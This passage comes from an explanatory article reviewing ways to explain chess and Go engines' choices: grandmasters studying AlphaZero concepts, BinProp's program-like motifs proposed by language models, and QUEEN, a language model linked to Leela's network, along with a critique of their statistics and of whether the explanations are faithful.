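All four improved, but the numbers are small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The researchers report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error is hard to reconcile with their other results. If the changes are whole numbers of puzzles and add up to 11, with eight rises and two falls, the standard error across concepts is at least 0.3, and the gain is less than three standard errors above zero. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept.

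The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. Every grandmaster studied AlphaZero's lines illustrating the concepts between the two sets of puzzles, and they may just have learned that the natural move was usually wrong in these puzzles. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players of this standard, who routinely look for surprising moves. A second group that studied equally surprising AlphaZero moves from unrelated positions would have tested it directly.

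The grandmasters never saw a name or description of any concept. This protected them from misleading labels and suited chess players, who are used to learning from sets of related puzzles, but it also means that nobody can say exactly what they learned. A player can object to Stockfish's old bonus for a rook on an open file because its condition is stated, whereas a grandmaster who has absorbed a pattern from four positions has no stated rule to show a colleague who disagrees.

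### Motifs written as short programs

By contrast, BinProp, a system that Press and Golubev presented in October 2026, states every idea in full as a short program that takes a position and returns true or false. They call such a program a motif. BinProp does not use the engine's activations.

BinProp first builds up a general collection of motifs. A language model proposes one at a time, 100 in all, and BinProp runs each on 100,000 positions that are good for the player to move and 100,000 that are bad. It then calculates:

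Δ = share of good positions where the motif is true − share of bad positions where it is true

The motif "the player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5 per cent of the good positions and 5.5 per cent of the bad ones, a difference (Δ) of 56 percentage points. BinProp rejects motifs with a Δ of one point or less, and those that largely repeat a better one.

To explain a particular move, BinProp compares positions that Stockfish reaches after that move with those it reaches after a weaker one. It ranks the motifs by Δ × fit, where fit is either the share of the first group in which the motif is true or the share of the second in which it is false, whichever is lower. Suppose a motif has a Δ of 12 points, is true in three of four positions after the better move, and is false in all four after the weaker one. The lower share is 0.75, so the motif's score is 12 × 0.75 = 9.

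A motif can separate the two groups because of an irrelevant detail. In one case, the motif "Black has a pawn on d6" separated them, although the pawn had little to do with who was better. To catch such motifs, Press and Golubev added nearby negatives, which are positions that also follow the better move, but in which the same player has since made a weaker move and lost the advantage. The pawn is still on d6, so the motif wrongly returns true.

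The final test uses 24 positions that the language model hasn't seen, eight from each of the three groups. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups. If an invented motif is right in all eight good positions, seven of the eight bad ones and two of the eight nearby negatives, it scores 25 per cent, despite being right in 17 of the 24 positions. The table shows average scores for 100 positions from master games, with four of the eight language models tested.

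| Language model | Asked directly for motifs | With BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% |
| Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% |

BinProp raised the average for all eight models, though for DeepSeek the 95 per cent interval for the gain includes zero. The scores are still low. A motif that classified positions at random would average about 35 per cent, because the score is the lowest of three accuracies that would each be around one half. Real motifs tend to classify similar positions the same way, so many of them get all the nearby negatives wrong and score zero. The average for Fable 5 therefore includes many failures, and high individual scores are more informative. One motif required an advanced white pawn and no black knight or bishop in White's half of the board. It scored 87.5 per cent, which a random motif would almost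 never do.

Part of the difficulty is choosing the right motif. Picking the best motif for each position in hindsight, from those that all eight models had selected, would have given an average of 66 per cent. The method also works in other games, but less consistently. It raised all eight models' scores in Go, but in draughts Fable 5's score fell from 35.5 to 24.1 per cent.

Fifteen titled chess players compared explanations from BinProp with those the same language models gave when asked directly, and preferred BinProp's in 59.9 per cent of 232 choices. The 95 per cent interval runs from 48.5 to 70.9 per cent, so the players may have had no real preference. When two of them judged the same question, they agreed only 63 per cent of the time. On questions where everyone agreed, the preference for BinProp rose to 74.6 per cent, but the interval, 48.4 to 94.7 per cent, still included 50 per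 cent. The study did not test whether reading the explanations improved anyone's play.

The evidence that the motifs contain useful chess knowledge is firmer. Press and Golubev gave each motif in a set of ten a weight, then added up the weights of those that were true in a position. Sets with higher test scores more often matched Stockfish's choice of the better of two continuations (correlation 0.66). The resulting evaluation has the same basic form as Shannon's 1950 formula, except that a language model proposed the terms.

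Some motifs are harder to read than that comparison suggests. Of Fable 5's 20 motifs, 19 combine several ideas. One of them can be true because of a profitable capture, a weak enemy pawn, an advanced passed pawn or an attack on the king, so a reader needs to know which condition applied. BinProp records which one did and fills in a sentence such as "White's bishop on d3 attacks g6 and h7". GPT-5.6 Sol then rewrites the text, and a script checks details such as where the pieces are. The test scores apply to the programs but not to this prose.

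### A language model connected to Leela

In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) trained one system, QUEEN, both to choose a move and to write the explanation. QUEEN uses cross-attention to connect a general language model with about 3 billion weights to a version of Leela's network with 240 million. As the language model produces each word, added components compare its activations with Leela's activations for the 64 squares and bring in a mixture of Leela's activations, weighted towards the best matches. The language model has 36 layers and Leela has 15, and the output of Leela's layer i enters just before layer 2i of the language model.

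The researchers first trained only this link, together with special symbols for the squares and pieces. They used questions whose answers a program could check, such as which pieces can give check or what stands on a given row after several more moves. Next, the language model learned the format of an explanation from examples GPT-5.6 Sol had written for 15,000 positions. In each of the seven rounds of self-improvement that followed, the system picked three promising moves in a position and explained the position after each one. Another language model merged the three explanations into one for the original position. The researchers discarded merged explanations whose lines Stockfish rated worse than the original ones, and trained the system on the rest.

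QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 to 2697 on the scale of the chess site Lichess, where the median grandmaster has a blitz rating of 2730. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2201. Each rating comes from only 32 games, and QUEEN's fell by 105 points in one round, so small differences between ratings mean little.

QUEEN's supporting lines, or principal variations, are weaker than its first moves. Bhaskar and colleagues count a move as a mistake if it lowers the expected win rate by at least 10 per cent compared with Stockfish's choice. In 1,000 ordinary positions, 97.1 per cent of QUEEN's first moves avoided a mistake, but only 66.6 per cent of its principal variations were free of them. Gemini did slightly worse on the variations, at 63.0 per cent. Readers can check QUEEN's lines with an engine, and would find a mistake in about a third of them.

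The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, rather than people, grade the prose on a scale from 1 to 5. It gave QUEEN 4.45 for fluency but 2.76 for its use of chess ideas, and gave its own explanations 3.61 for chess ideas. A model may favour its own style, but the researchers accept that QUEEN's use of chess ideas is a real weakness. If QUEEN invents a fork or a pin that isn't on the board, the merging step can carry the error into the next round of training.

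In a separate trial, they replaced GPT-5.6 Sol's examples with sentences generated from Stockfish's old handwritten evaluation. After initial training and three rounds of improvement, that version was rated 2497, compared with 2346 for QUEEN at the same stage. The terms Stockfish's developers deleted in 2023 were therefore at least as good a starting point for playing strength as GPT-5.6 Sol's examples, although these ratings don't measure the quality of the explanations.

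### Useful lessons and faithful explanations

To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers have to change what it describes. If a concept led an engine to choose a move, weakening that concept in the engine's activations should make the move less likely. Jenner and colleagues did something similar when they replaced Leela's activations for a future move.

The concepts that the grandmasters studied came from AlphaZero's own activations, but a direction that separates preferred lines from rejected ones may only accompany whatever AlphaZero used to choose between them. In the 2023 version of the study, Schut and colleagues tested the effect of amplifying concepts inside the network, but only with concepts that people had labelled, not the new ones they taught. The experiments with student networks and grandmasters measured usefulness, because a learner succeeded by finding AlphaZero's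 move. Both kinds of learner were taught from AlphaZero's choices, not given the direction itself, so they may have picked up a different idea that led to the same moves.

BinProp's tests also concern usefulness, and Press and Golubev don't present the motifs as the engine's own reasoning. For example, they applied the method to AlphaGo's move 37 and found three motifs that hold after it but not after KataGo's three preferred alternatives. The explanation relies on KataGo's evaluations and uses nothing from inside AlphaGo, so it would be the same if a person had played the move.

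Explanations based on a network's activations aren't necessarily more useful. Press and Golubev compared BinProp with an earlier method that uses probes to find the five most relevant concepts in Leela's activations, then has a language model write about them. With Fable 5 as the language model, the earlier method scored 5.1 per cent on their test and BinProp scored 29.6 per cent. The earlier method's explanations might not be faithful either, because they rely on probes.

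QUEEN depends on Leela's activations. When the researchers replaced them with a written list of the pieces and their squares, an early version's rating fell from 1782 to 514. This drop doesn't show that QUEEN's sentences describe what the activations contribute. Bhaskar and colleagues worried that QUEEN might simply copy Leela's choice and attach a justification. They tested this in 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, and QUEEN chose a different move from Leela in 538 of them. This is good evidence against simple copying, but it also means that QUEEN's explanations can't explain Leela's choices. QUEEN could still choose its own move first and then produce reasons for it. In one published example, the best move appears near the start of the text and the reasons come afterwards.

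Most of these questions matter to someone who has to predict an engine's mistakes, but a player who wants to improve can ignore them, because a motif that helps in new positions is worth knowing wherever it came from. One Go motif that Press and Golubev describe compares how many stones each player has in groups that are close to capture, with no more than two liberties left. It is sensible advice, and it helps to separate positions that KataGo rates as good from those it rates as bad. But anyone who took it for KataGo's own reasoning would expect the program to detect when a large ring of its stones was running out of liberties. KataGo often fails to do this, which is why an amateur can beat it.
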